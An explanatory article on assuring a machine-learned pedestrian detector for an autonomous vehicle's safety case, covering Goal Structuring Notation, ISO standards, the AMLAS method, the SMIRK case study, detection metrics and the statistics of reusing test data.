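# Creating and testing a learned component for an autonomous vehicle's safety case

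## What a safety case asks of a learned component

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety standards and regulations for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already require one. For an autonomous vehicle, the case has to cover both software that engineers write line by line and components that they train on data. These learned components mostly handle perception, turning camera images and other sensor readings into a list of what is around the car and where. If the pedestrian detector misses a pedestrian, the software that decides when to brake may never receive the information it needs. The vehicle's safety case therefore has to contain a smaller safety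 case for the detector.

Whether a learned component is safe enough depends on its context. The same detector can be safe enough in a slow car with good brakes and dangerous in a fast one, and a high score on a standard set of images does not show which is the case. Safety engineers therefore start from the vehicle's hazards and use them to work out what the component must do.

### Claims, context and evidence

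Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which grew out of work at the University of York in the 1990s. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains the notation, and the current reference is the club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In the diagram, a claim is a "goal", a "strategy" explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, and a "solution" is a piece of evidence at the bottom. "Context" boxes state the conditions under which a claim holds. Assumptions and justifications have their own boxes so that a reviewer can find and dispute them.

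A small argument for a pedestrian detector might run as follows.

- Goal 1: the detector meets its safety requirements in the defined environment.
  - Context: rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h.
  - Assumption: the vehicle's hazard analysis found the right requirements.
  - Strategy: argue over each requirement in turn.
    - Goal 2: the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m.
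      - Solution: results of an independent test.
    - Goal 3: the detector produces at most one false detection per 1,000 images.
      - Solution: results of the same test.

A reviewer can challenge this argument in several places. The test images may not resemble rural roads. Goals 2 and 3 may both be true without establishing goal 1, for example because nobody wrote a requirement for pedestrians who stand still. The diagram cannot resolve these doubts, but it does show which part of the argument each one affects.

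Safety cases for different systems share much of their structure, so safety engineers keep templates, called argument patterns, with blanks for the details. Paterson and colleagues see reuse as attractive but also dangerous, because an argument that was sound for one system can be wrong for another.

### Why a trained network breaks the usual path

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) sets out the established process for developing ordinary vehicle software. Engineers specify the software safety requirements, design the architecture, design and write each unit, verify the units, integrate them and test the result. A reviewer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it, and then to the test that exercises that code.

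No single parameter of a trained network corresponds to a requirement, so engineers cannot trace a requirement to the part that implements it. In supervised learning, the kind relevant here, engineers collect pairs of inputs and correct answers, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). They assume that some unknown function f gives the correct answer for every input, and they look for a function h that comes close to it. Training adjusts the parameters of h, often millions of them, to reduce a "loss", which measures how far its answers are from the correct ones. One frame from a high-definition camera holds over six million values. Engineers train a network because nobody can write down which combinations of those values amount to a pedestrian. The data set therefore replaces the detailed specification, and evidence has to come from how the developers chose the data and the model, and from how the finished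 model behaves on new inputs.

The idea of a fault is also hard to apply to a learned component. The standard just mentioned belongs to the ISO 26262 series on functional safety, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems but not their nominal performance. Yet a network can run as built, on working hardware, and still fail to detect someone in a dark coat. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers that kind of hazard. It addresses risk from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or inadequate system performance, for driving automation from level 1 to level 5, and excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. The third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), overlaps with both because it covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware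 errors in a vehicle's AI elements. It concentrates on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

ISO is revising all three, but the published editions remain current for now. On 14 October 2026 it opened a twelve-week ballot on new drafts of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on supporting processes, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*, the guidelines. The revision of ISO 21448 is at an earlier stage, and ISO began a study of a working draft on 3 July 2026. The AI document is a "publicly available specification" and not yet a full International Standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and abandoned two preliminary projects for its successor. ISO's work programme now includes a full ISO 8800 series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, registered on 7 October 2026, will define the vocabulary, and a second part,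 also registered, will cover general requirements and a safety lifecycle.

Standards such as ISO 21448 state at a high level what a safety case must provide. The hardest question, how to gather the evidence and argue that there is enough of it, is left to the developer.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method from the University of York for that missing part. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out its first version, mainly for models that finish learning before they go into service.

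1. Safety assurance scoping: engineers take the safety requirements of the whole vehicle and work out which of them fall to the learned component.
2. Safety requirements: they restate these as ML safety requirements, which are things one can measure about a model.
3. Data management: they decide what the data must contain, then collect or generate the data and check them.
4. Model learning: developers train candidate models, test them on data held back from training, choose one, and keep a development log of their decisions and reasons.
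5. Model verification: people independent of the developers test the chosen model on data that the developers never saw, and where they can, they prove some of its properties mathematically.
6. Model deployment: engineers install the model in the vehicle's system and test the two together.

The engineers create the model in stage 4 and verify it in stage 5. Most of the evidence about the model's own behaviour comes from these two stages, but both depend on how well the earlier stages were done. At the end of every stage, the engineers fill in an argument pattern, and the completed patterns together make up the component's safety case. If verification reveals a condition in which the model fails, the team may have to return to an earlier stage to collect more data, or go back further and rewrite a requirement.

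How a vehicle-level requirement becomes a number is easiest to see in the stop-sign example that Paterson and colleagues work through. They begin with how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, judged for instance against a careful and competent human driver. The number of signs that a car meets in 1,000 miles then gives the tolerable chance of missing any one of them. The camera takes many frames of each sign as the car approaches, so the software has several chances, and the frame rate determines how many detections it needs. Braking distance determines how early it needs them. Out of this come three requirements:

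- the component must detect the sign, in its correct location, in 95% of frames within 80 m;
- it must report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames;
- it must place the sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

Stage 2 then combines all three requirements into one, a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. This common score for object detectors reflects how many objects a model finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it places them. The numbers are illustrative, and combining the requirements is the weakest step. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single threshold rarely captures safety, and a combined score can stay high while one of the measures in it gets worse. They therefore want engineers to show, from the development data, that a model which reaches the combined score also meets the three original requirements.

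### SMIRK, a safety case in public

Companies rarely publish a whole safety case, so it is hard to see how the stages work in practice. A Swedish group of research institutes and engineering firms built SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, partly to provide a public example. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the system and gives the complete AMLAS argument for its learned component. The code, data and safety case are all open.

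SMIRK is a driver-assistance system at Level 1 on the scale set by SAE, an engineering society. At that level, a system helps with either steering or speed, and a human does the rest. SMIRK only brakes. It exists only in a commercial simulator called ESI Pro-SiVIC, and Borg and colleagues warn that it should never be used in a real vehicle.

The system has a radar and one forward-facing camera. It works in this order:

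1. The radar detects an object ahead, and the software calculates the time to collision, assuming that neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction.
2. If that time is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to the pedestrian detector. This is a YOLOv5s network, a small version of a widely used open-source object detector, with about 7.5 million parameters. It draws a box around anything that it classifies as a pedestrian.
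3. If there is a box, the image goes to an anomaly detector, a second network that rejects images unlike the training data.
4. A set of hand-written rules checks the result for plausibility. One of them is that pedestrians do not fly.
5. If everything agrees, the car brakes at full power.

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. It rebuilds images similar to its training data well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image is unlike the training data. Once an object fails this check, SMIRK continues to reject it regardless of what later frames contain. This guards against braking for a traffic cone, but one wrong rejection of a real pedestrian cancels braking for that whole encounter.

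The operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, is deliberately narrow. SMIRK drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, with clear lane markings and no other traffic. It operates only in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. At most one pedestrian is present, upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so that they could finish the safety case, which was still large.

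SMIRK's hazard analysis identifies two hazards. The system can miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, or it can brake for no reason, which is called ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe hazard, with a high risk of death, but the analysis rates it as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the analysis rates its controllability as very low because the driver cannot counteract it. The controllability rating for a missed pedestrian depends on SMIRK being a Level 1 system. In a car with no driver, nobody could brake when the system fails to, so the same detector would need a stronger safety argument.

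### Three sets of data

AMLAS divides the data by who may use them and when. Developers train and tune the model on the development data and compare finished candidates on the internal test data. They have no access to the verification data until they have declared a model ready. The verification data are then used for the independent test.

Developers need a third data set for verification, besides the training and internal test sets, because choosing between models also fits the result to the data used to choose. If they try fifty candidates on the same internal test images and keep the best one, they have partly picked the model that was lucky on those images. Paterson and colleagues want development data to be balanced and complete, and verification data to lean towards realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble, such as fog combined with low light and a half-hidden sign. The failure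 rate on such a verification set therefore does not estimate the failure rate on the road.

Borg and colleagues split SMIRK's data by the simulator's eight human figures. The development data contain a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in business dress. Two other figures appear only in the internal test data. The verification data contain the last three, a woman in business dress, a child and a male construction worker, so the model never trained on a child. Borg and colleagues kept the figures separate because images within such a narrow ODD vary little, and a figure that appeared in two sets would have made the later test too easy.

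### Counting detections

A detector outputs a box, so somebody has to decide how closely the box must fit the object to count as a correct detection. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. Each box has an area of 4,000. The overlap is 30 × 100 = 3,000 and the combined area is 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6. If the detector's box were another 10 pixels to the right, the overlap would fall to 2,000, the combined area would rise to 6,000 and the IoU would drop to 0.33. SMIRK's threshold is 0.5, so the first box counts as correct and the second does not, although it still covers half of the true box.

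With that line in place, the basic counts are these:

- A true positive is a predicted box that fits a real pedestrian well enough.
- A false positive is a predicted box that does not, either because it fits badly or because nobody is there.
- A miss, or false negative, is a pedestrian whom the detector fails to find.

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of pedestrians found, TP / (TP + FN), and the miss rate is 100% minus recall. True negatives have no useful meaning here because every empty patch of every image would count as one, so Borg and colleagues report false positives per image.

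Suppose a detector runs on 1,000 images with one pedestrian in each. It draws 940 good boxes and 10 poor ones, and in 50 images it draws nothing. Precision is 940 / 950, or 98.9%, and the rate of false positives per image is 10 / 1,000, or 1%. Recall depends on what counts as a miss. Most benchmarks would also count the 10 badly boxed pedestrians as misses, which makes recall 94%. SMIRK counts a miss only when there is no box, so its recall would be 940 / 990, or 94.9%, and its miss rate correspondingly lower. The gap is small here but grows with the number of poor boxes, so comparing SMIRK's figures with another detector's requires checking how each counts misses.

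Every box has a confidence score, so the developers can trade one kind of error for the other by changing the cut-off. A higher cut-off removes false positives but causes more misses.

None of these counts directly measures hazards. Borg and colleagues show a box with an IoU of 0.3 that their rule counts as a false positive, although it sits on a real pedestrian. The ground-truth box was probably too large because a single visible pixel below the arm had stretched it. If that pedestrian had been in the car's path, braking would have been right.

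### SMIRK's numerical requirements

The requirements for the pedestrian detector apply once the radar reports a possible collision within four seconds. At 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 m in that time, which is consistent with the 80 m limit in most of the requirements.

| What the team measures | Requirement | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified (accuracy) | at least 93% | within 80 m |
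| Misses | at most 7% | within 50 m |
| False positives per image | at most 0.1% | within 80 m |
| Runs of five images, taken at ten per second | at most one miss per run, in 99% of runs | within 80 m |
| Error in the pedestrian's position | at most 50 cm | within 80 m |
| Processing speed | at least ten images per second | in the simulator |

The other requirements are not quantified. The detector must cope with pedestrians of any size and appearance, in any upright pose, in every situation inside the ODD. The component as a whole must reject inputs that do not resemble the training data.

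The limit on false positives would be too loose for a detector working alone. At ten images per second, 0.1% means one false box every 100 seconds on average. That rate is acceptable in SMIRK because the system uses the camera image only when the radar has already found something on a collision course. The requirement on runs of five images is strict. If misses were independent from frame to frame, a detector that missed 7% of frames would meet it in about 96% of runs. To reach 99%, it would have to miss only about 3% of frames.

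The 93% has a simpler origin than the stop-sign figures. Borg and colleagues took it from an example in the AMLAS guidance instead of calculating it from a tolerable number of collisions. They then checked that it worked for SMIRK, first in a feasibility study and later in simulated tests of the whole system. A detector that reaches 93% meets its requirement, but the argument that 93% is safe enough depends on those simulated tests.

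## Evidence from development: creating and choosing the model

Once the requirements are quantified, the developers can start training, which is stage 4 of AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues split this stage into three activities, numbered continuously from the earlier stages. The developers create candidate models in Activity 10, test them and select one in Activity 11, and write the argument that they developed the model properly in Activity 12. This stage produces internal test results and a development log, which support different claims.

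### Activity 10: creating candidates

Developers first choose the type of model. The guidance lets them rely on expert knowledge and past practice, as long as they record the reason. A decision tree may suit better than a neural network when a doctor needs to follow how a system reached a prognosis from a few measurements. For camera images, developers usually choose a deep neural network because it can extract features from raw pixels. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues pick YOLO because other teams have already used it for perception in autonomous driving. SMIRK also uses a detector from the YOLO family. This track record is a good reason to try YOLO, but it is weak evidence that the model will find 95% of stop signs within 80 m.

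Developers next choose the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training rather than learned from data. They include the size of the network, the number of passes through the data (epochs) and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Each combination gives a different candidate model. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, note that there are usually too many hyperparameters to tune by hand, so developers search automatically, for instance by trying random combinations. They also warn that a search method that worked well may not do so after the model or the data change. Developers therefore need to justify their settings again after such a change.

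Much of the tuning is meant to prevent overfitting, where a model does well on the development data but badly on other data. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a team that adds simulated images to real ones because hazardous situations are hard to record. The real images contain sensor noise and the simulated ones contain rendering flaws. A model flexible enough to fit both can learn a needlessly complicated boundary between "safe" and "hazardous". Since the simulated images contain more of the hazards, it could also learn to treat rendering flaws as a sign of danger.

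Developers have several standard defences, and each brings a choice that they have to justify:

- In k-fold cross-validation, they divide the development data into k parts, train k times with a different part left out each time, and average the errors on the parts left out. With driving data, the division matters more than k. If neighbouring frames of one video land in different parts, the model faces near-copies of images it trained on.
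- Early stopping means ending the training when the error on held-out data begins to rise, or when progress stalls. One log entry in the guidance gives the rule as a loss that stays within a small margin for ten iterations. The margin and the ten are both choices.
- Regularisation adds a penalty for complexity, so that training minimises loss + λ × complexity instead of the loss alone. If λ is too small it has no effect, and if it is too large the model becomes too simple for the task. Dropout, a common form for deep networks, ignores a different random subset of neurons at each training step so that the model does not depend too heavily on any one of them.

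Transfer learning saves time by starting from a network that somebody has already trained. In the stop-sign example, the developers start from the weights of an autonomous truck's perception system, reasoning that road scenes look similar from both vehicles. That may be true of most features, but a truck's camera is usually higher than a car's and views signs from a different angle. Ashmore and colleagues note that faults can transfer along with the useful features, and they list checking an existing model for faults as an unsolved problem. A team that does not know which images were used to train the original network also cannot rule out that they included some of its own test images.

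Techniques can also interfere with one another. Paterson and colleagues ask developers who combine techniques in a new way to show that each still has the expected effect.

### Activity 11: testing and choosing

The team then tests each candidate on the internal test data. If no candidate meets the requirements, the team revisits the data or the requirements. Since the developers cannot trace an error to one part of the network, they have to look for patterns in the failures. In one example from the guidance, a disproportionate number of the misclassified images were taken in bright sunlight, so the team collects more images in those conditions. The team cannot loosen a limit derived from braking distances just because no model met it. A looser limit needs its own argument at the level of the vehicle.

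Often the problem is instead that several candidates pass. Paterson and colleagues suggest plotting each candidate's rate of missed signs against its rate of false signs and finding the Pareto front. A candidate is on the front if no other candidate is at least as good on both counts and better on one. The following figures are invented, but the limits come from the stop-sign example: at most 5% of signs missed per frame and false signs in fewer than 1% of frames.

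| Candidate | Missed signs | False signs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 0.9% | on the front |
| B | 3.0% | 0.5% | on the front |
| C | 3.5% | 0.7% | worse than B on both counts |
| D | 4.5% | 0.2% | on the front |
| E | 6.0% | 0.1% | misses too many signs |

The plot rules out C, but to choose between A, B and D the developers have to compare the harm of missing a sign in one frame with the harm of seeing a sign that is not there. If one percentage point of false signs does r times as much harm as one point of missed signs, A is the best choice when r is below 2.5, B when it is between 2.5 and 5, and D when it is higher. Two considerations increase r. First, a miss in a single frame may do little harm because the car has another chance in the next frame, whereas a false sign can make it brake on a main road. Second, most frames on a journey contain no stop sign, so the car has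 many more chances to see a false sign than to miss a real one.

The right balance can also depend on where the car drives. Hawkins and colleagues describe five models that all reach the minimum accuracy on ten classes of object, with each model better than the others at one class. They note that the best choice may differ between rural and urban roads. Cost and computing power also influence the choice, which AMLAS allows if the developers show that the model still meets its safety requirements.

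### Activity 12: the log and the argument

The development log has to justify every key decision and state how it affected the model's performance or robustness. In practice, that means recording:

- the type of model and the reason for choosing it;
- the software tools, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow;
- changes to the hyperparameters and what each change did;
- the measures against overfitting, including the rule for ending training;
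- each threshold and the target that determined it;
- the final choice among the candidates and the trade-off behind it.

In Activity 12, the developers fit this material into an argument pattern. Its numbering skips G4.4.

| Claim | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G4.1 | The development of the model was sufficient | G4.2 and G4.3 |
| G4.2 | The chosen model meets the ML safety requirements on the internal test data | Internal test results, with a justification that they are good enough to show this |
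| G4.3 | The development approach was sufficient | G4.5, G4.6 and G4.7 |
| G4.5 | The type of model suits the requirements | Development log |
| G4.6 | The model's parameters suit the requirements | Development log |
| G4.7 | The development process was appropriate | Development log, including the reasons for the choice of tools |

Only G4.2 rests on evidence of how the model behaved. The three claims under G4.3 rest on the developers' account of their reasoning, and good reasoning can still produce a bad detector. For example, a team could document its early stopping, its regularisation and its choice of YOLO perfectly and still have no images of pedestrians in bright sunlight. The log records the developers' reasons for their choices, which a reviewer can dispute, but it is not evidence that the model is safe.

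The development log is still worth having because some weaknesses don't appear in the test results. Developers could reach a score of 96% after trying one candidate or five hundred, and only the log can show how many they tried. The log also helps when a test fails, because a record of what each change did is one of the few guides to what to change next.

### How SMIRK's developers trained the detector

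Borg and colleagues chose YOLOv5s because its makers' published measurements suggested the best balance of speed and accuracy, then checked that it was feasible in their own set-up. They kept the architecture and most of the default settings. They trained the model from scratch, so it inherited no faults from an earlier one.

The developers used about 80% of the development data for training and the remaining 27,843 images as a validation set for tuning. They kept all frames from each video in the same set, because otherwise the two sets would have contained almost identical images. They also kept the mix of objects and scenarios the same in both sets.

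In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) measured the effect of such overlap in NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for models that plan a car's path directly from sensor data. They found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. They divided the map into separate training and test areas, retrained the models, and compared the original and retrained versions on scenes that neither had trained on. The three models with cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower (out of 100) when they had not trained in the test area, while a model with no view of the road scored only 1.5 points lower. For one planner, the gap was 6.9 points where one of the original training drives had passed and 0.7 elsewhere. The original versions also predicted stretches of road that no camera could see, so they had partly memorised the test locations.

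SMIRK's data are split so that no video appears in more than one set, but the sets share the same scenery. The car stood still while the simulator generated the data, and the scenes barely vary apart from moving clouds. The internal test data therefore show how well the detector handles new people against familiar scenery. Borg and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that the images contain very few things other than pedestrians. A script placed everything that appeared in front of the car. The detector learned to tell pedestrians from simple shapes only after the developers added images of cylinders, which make up 0.23% of the development data.

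The developers trained the model for ten epochs, in batches of eight images. They did not log a reason for choosing ten epochs, but they did log that they set the confidence threshold at 0.448 because, on the validation set, that value met the limit of 0.1% false positives per image with a safety margin. This is similar to the example entry in the AMLAS guidance, which includes both a threshold and the target that determined it.

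Borg and colleagues ranked candidate models only by average precision at an IoU of 0.5, which is easier to interpret than YOLOv5's default score and matches their definition of a correct detection. The default score gives that measure 10% of the weight and gives the other 90% to mean average precision over ten IoU values from 0.5 to 0.95, which favours tightly fitting boxes. The team considered adding terms for fairness or for particular groups of pedestrians but decided against it for simplicity, so the score did not specifically favour a candidate that did well on a difficult minority of images.

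The anomaly detector took more experimenting. With the whole camera image as input, it detected nightfall or heavy fog, but a traffic cone changed too few pixels to be detected. The developers then tried three ways of cropping the image around the detected object. The best was to stretch the contents of the bounding box to the average proportions of a pedestrian. It still could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people at close range, probably because few training images showed anyone that near. The developers compared several cut-off distances on the validation set and switched the anomaly detector off for objects closer than 10 m.

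### SMIRK's internal results

The internal test data contain 139,526 images, of which 135,139 include a pedestrian. The requirements apply only up to 80 m or 50 m, so the rates below come from the 105,588 images within 80 m and the 61,845 within 50 m.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
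| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.21% | 0.24% |

For the runs of five images, Borg and colleagues apply a limit of 3% in their results table, although the requirement as written implies 1%. The detector meets both limits here. Its position errors are also well within the 50 cm limit, with a median of 1.0 cm and a maximum of 12.7 cm.

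The detector alone failed one requirement. It drew 444 false boxes within 80 m, about four times the limit, although the developers had set its threshold to meet that limit. They had tuned the threshold on a validation set that contained cylinders, like the training data, and it did not carry over to the internal test data, which contained cones and spheres that the detector had never seen. Adding the anomaly detector reduced the number to 13, all of them badly fitting boxes around real pedestrians. The requirement applies to the whole component, which includes the anomaly detector, so the component passes. Borg and colleagues take the detector's failure as evidence that it needs this safeguard.

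The published counts show that the 0.42% depends heavily on the mix of images. Only about 4,100 of the images within 80 m contain no pedestrian, and nearly all the false boxes were in those. The detector alone produced roughly one false pedestrian for every ten images without a person. If half the objects that the radar passed on were cones, its false-detection rate would be about 5% per image, fifty times the limit. The argument against ghost braking then depends mostly on the anomaly detector, and the internal evidence for that detector comes from 40 simulated crossings by two shapes.

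The 96.0%, by contrast, understates the detector's performance. Borg and colleagues divided the number of pedestrians found by the number of all images, including those with nobody in them, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.1%. The detector found 99.8% of the pedestrians present within 80 m. The counts also show that Borg and colleagues counted a pedestrian with a badly fitting box as both a miss and a false positive, contrary to the definition they give, but this affects only a few images.

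Most of the detector's misses were pedestrians partly outside the frame. Borg and colleagues report results for slices of the data, including one of 778 images showing such pedestrians. The detector missed 169 of them, or 22%. It missed 191 in the entire internal test set, so nearly nine in ten misses came from about half a percent of the images. The anomaly detector raised the number of misses in this slice to 185. The danger depends on the situation, since someone at the edge of the picture may still be several steps from the car's path or may be entering it at close range.

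### Training the same model twice

All these figures describe one trained detector, and training involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training images. Even with a fixed seed, graphics processors can give slightly different results from run to run. *Investigating the Impact of Randomness on Reproducibility in Computer Vision* (2024) compared ordinary runs with fully deterministic ones, and on a mammography task the scores changed by up to 2%, down for one seed and up for another.

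The seed's effect seems to depend largely on the amount of data. *Order Matters* (2026) reports four detectors trained three times each on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Their average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.06 to 0.15 points. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) gives 51.46 ± 0.82 for a detector trained five times on Cityscapes, a smaller set of street scenes. With only a few examples per class, the result can depend heavily on the seed. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports a standard deviation that averages 28% of the mean score across eight data sets, and on one of them three seeds gave 24.10, 11.02 and 13.24.

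SMIRK's developers had plenty of images, but they are very similar, so it is hard to guess where the detector would fall in this range. Retraining it with a few more seeds would show this, and at ten epochs per run would probably take little compute.

A small spread across seeds gives only limited reassurance, because a repeatable score can still be too high. *CLOVER* (2026), a driving planner, had NAVSIM scores within 0.02 points of each other across three seeds, but Poh and colleagues found that other models' scores on the same benchmark were inflated by several points. Averages can also hide poor performance on small groups. If a retrained SMIRK detector missed another 100 of the 778 pedestrians at the edge of the frame, its overall miss rate would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points.

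Two models with the same score can also make different mistakes. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) distinguishes accuracy from "churn", the share of inputs on which two trained versions disagree. If two versions of a detector each miss 50 of 1,000 pedestrians, they may miss the same 50, or they may miss entirely different ones and so disagree on 100.

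For a safety case, this means that test results apply only to the set of weights that was tested. A team that adds some sunlit images and retrains has a new model and cannot assume that the old results still hold, even for images taken in the shade. It may also be unable to recreate the old model. Ashmore and colleagues note that reproducing a deep network's training is rarely straightforward and requires careful management of versions and settings, which machine-learning teams often neglect. A useful log would therefore also record the seed, the hardware, and the exact versions of the data and software.

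Developers can also exploit the variation, often without meaning to. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) describes an earlier study by Picard, who trained image classifiers with up to 10,000 seeds. Most scored about the same, but outliers that looked much better were easy to find. A team that trains with many seeds and keeps the model with the best internal result may be keeping such an outlier.

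### Repeated use of one internal test set

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) quantifies the selection effect that makes separate verification data necessary. A team compares 50 candidate models on the same 200 test cases and keeps the best one, which scores 92%. That model scores 86% on another 200 previously unused cases.

Chance alone can explain a gap of this size. If a model's true accuracy is 86%, its score on 200 cases has a standard error of √(0.86 × 0.14 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. If 50 models all had this accuracy and their scores were independent, the best score would on average be about 2.25 standard errors, or 5.5 points, higher, at about 91.5%. With 10,000 cases, the difference would be less than one point. Real candidates also tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the effect further.

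Fregonara and colleagues measured how large this bias is in practice by training 36,000 models, covering 40 combinations of model type and task in image classification and language. For each combination, they tried 30 random settings and repeated the whole procedure 30 times. They compared the setting that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set inflated the score in all 40 combinations, but usually only slightly. The increase was 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and at most 2.81 points on a small language task. In 35 combinations, it was smaller than the normal variation between repeats. When every model had the same advantage, the ranking barely changed and the top model stayed the same on all five tasks.

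Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the practical risk is smaller than worst-case theory predicts. That seems right for comparing models. But a safety case compares one model with a fixed limit, and a bias that improves every candidate's score equally can make them all appear to meet it. An error of 0.1 percentage points would not change a ranking, but it is as large as SMIRK's entire allowance for false positives.

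The effects may be small because developers usually have few ways to fit a test set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses a proposal by Arora and Zhang to measure the risk of overfitting by how much information it takes to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. By that measure, SMIRK's risk looks fairly low, because "Standard YOLOv5s, default settings, ten epochs, threshold 0.448" is a short description and the threshold came from the validation set. However, a reviewer cannot confirm this because the log does not include the number of candidates the developers tested.

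Fregonara and colleagues also used random search, in which no setting depends on an earlier result. Real developers look at the last score before they decide what to try next. *TAME* (2026), which deals with systems that improve themselves in repeated rounds, gives a bound on the error of a test score under this kind of reuse:

ε = √[(k ln(T + 1) + ln(2KmT/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of test items in each category, K the number of categories, T the number of rounds, m the number of models tested per round, k the number of times a new model may replace the old one before the team must collect new test items, and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. With one category of 10,000 independent images, 50 rounds of one model each, at most five replacements and δ = 5%, the bound is 3.7 percentage points. The standard bound of the same type for a single model tested once is 1.4 points. Reusing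 the test items makes the guarantee almost three times as loose, though the actual error may be far smaller.

The bound also holds only if developers learn nothing from the test set except whether each candidate passed. Developers following AMLAS are expected to learn much more. In the sunlight example, they study the misclassified images and collect new training data to match. This is sensible and probably makes the car safer, but the same test images no longer give an independent check of how the model handles sunlight.

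*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) describes two ways to limit the damage from reusing test data. Developers can use a "reusable holdout", which controls their access to the test data through methods from differential privacy and guarantees the accuracy of the answers, or they can be allowed only one assessment. A team that follows AMLAS can take a practical middle course by logging every use of the internal test data and replacing any images whose failures it has studied. The same rule has to cover the verification data. If the detector fails there and the developers see which images caused the failure, the retrained model has to be verified on new images.

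## Evidence from independent tests: results on verification data

Stage 5 of AMLAS begins when the developers declare a model ready and hand it over to a separate verification team. Hawkins and colleagues divide the stage into Activity 13, in which the team tests the model on the verification data, and Activity 14, in which the team turns the results into an argument.

### Activity 13: testing the chosen model

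The team starts with the ML safety requirements, the verification data and the model. It must verify each requirement with at least one activity, so that a good result on one can't hide another that nobody checked. The team tests most requirements on data, and can prove a few narrow properties mathematically. Some requirements need human judgement. For example, if clinicians must be able to interpret a model's map of a retina, the team can show them the map without the diagnosis and see whether they understand it.

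Turning a requirement into a test also takes judgement. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson call this step "requirement encoding" in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*. The team has to know the application well enough to test what the requirement implies, and the technology well enough to look for typical weaknesses such as overfitting. For example, one of SMIRK's requirements is that the detector must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. The team still has to decide which appearances to test, and whether the detector must reach 93% for each of them or only on average.

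Hawkins and colleagues want testers to concentrate on boundary cases and on conditions known to cause trouble. The first round of tests can be inconclusive. In one of their examples, a network predicts a car's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and precipitation. The team tests it at evenly spaced values, and it is safe at all but three isolated points. Each failure could be a single odd point or part of a larger unsafe region between the tested values, so the team needs more data around all three.

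The more critical the model, the more independent the testers must be of its developers. At a minimum, the verification data must be separate from the development data. For a more critical model, the testers may also need to belong to a different team or organisation. The guidance gives no scale for matching independence to criticality, so each project has to justify its own choice.

The team uses the verification log to record each test, the reason for it, the parameters and bounds used, and how the team kept the verification data away from the developers. Paterson and colleagues (2025) label this document the "verification data justification" in their process diagram, which puts more emphasis on why the data are good enough.

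### Why the data stay hidden

A detector might miss a man carrying a ladder in ten verification images. If the developers see the images, they can add them to the training data, and the next model will probably find him. The verification score will then rise without showing whether the model can find a woman with a ladder or a man with a pram. Once the ten images have been used for training, they show only that the model can handle those images, and are no longer evidence about the whole class of failures they represented.

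Hawkins and colleagues make essentially this argument for hiding the data, and they support it with reasoning, not an experiment. The slight inflation that Fregonara and colleagues measured is weak evidence about this risk, because they never trained a model on the images it had failed.

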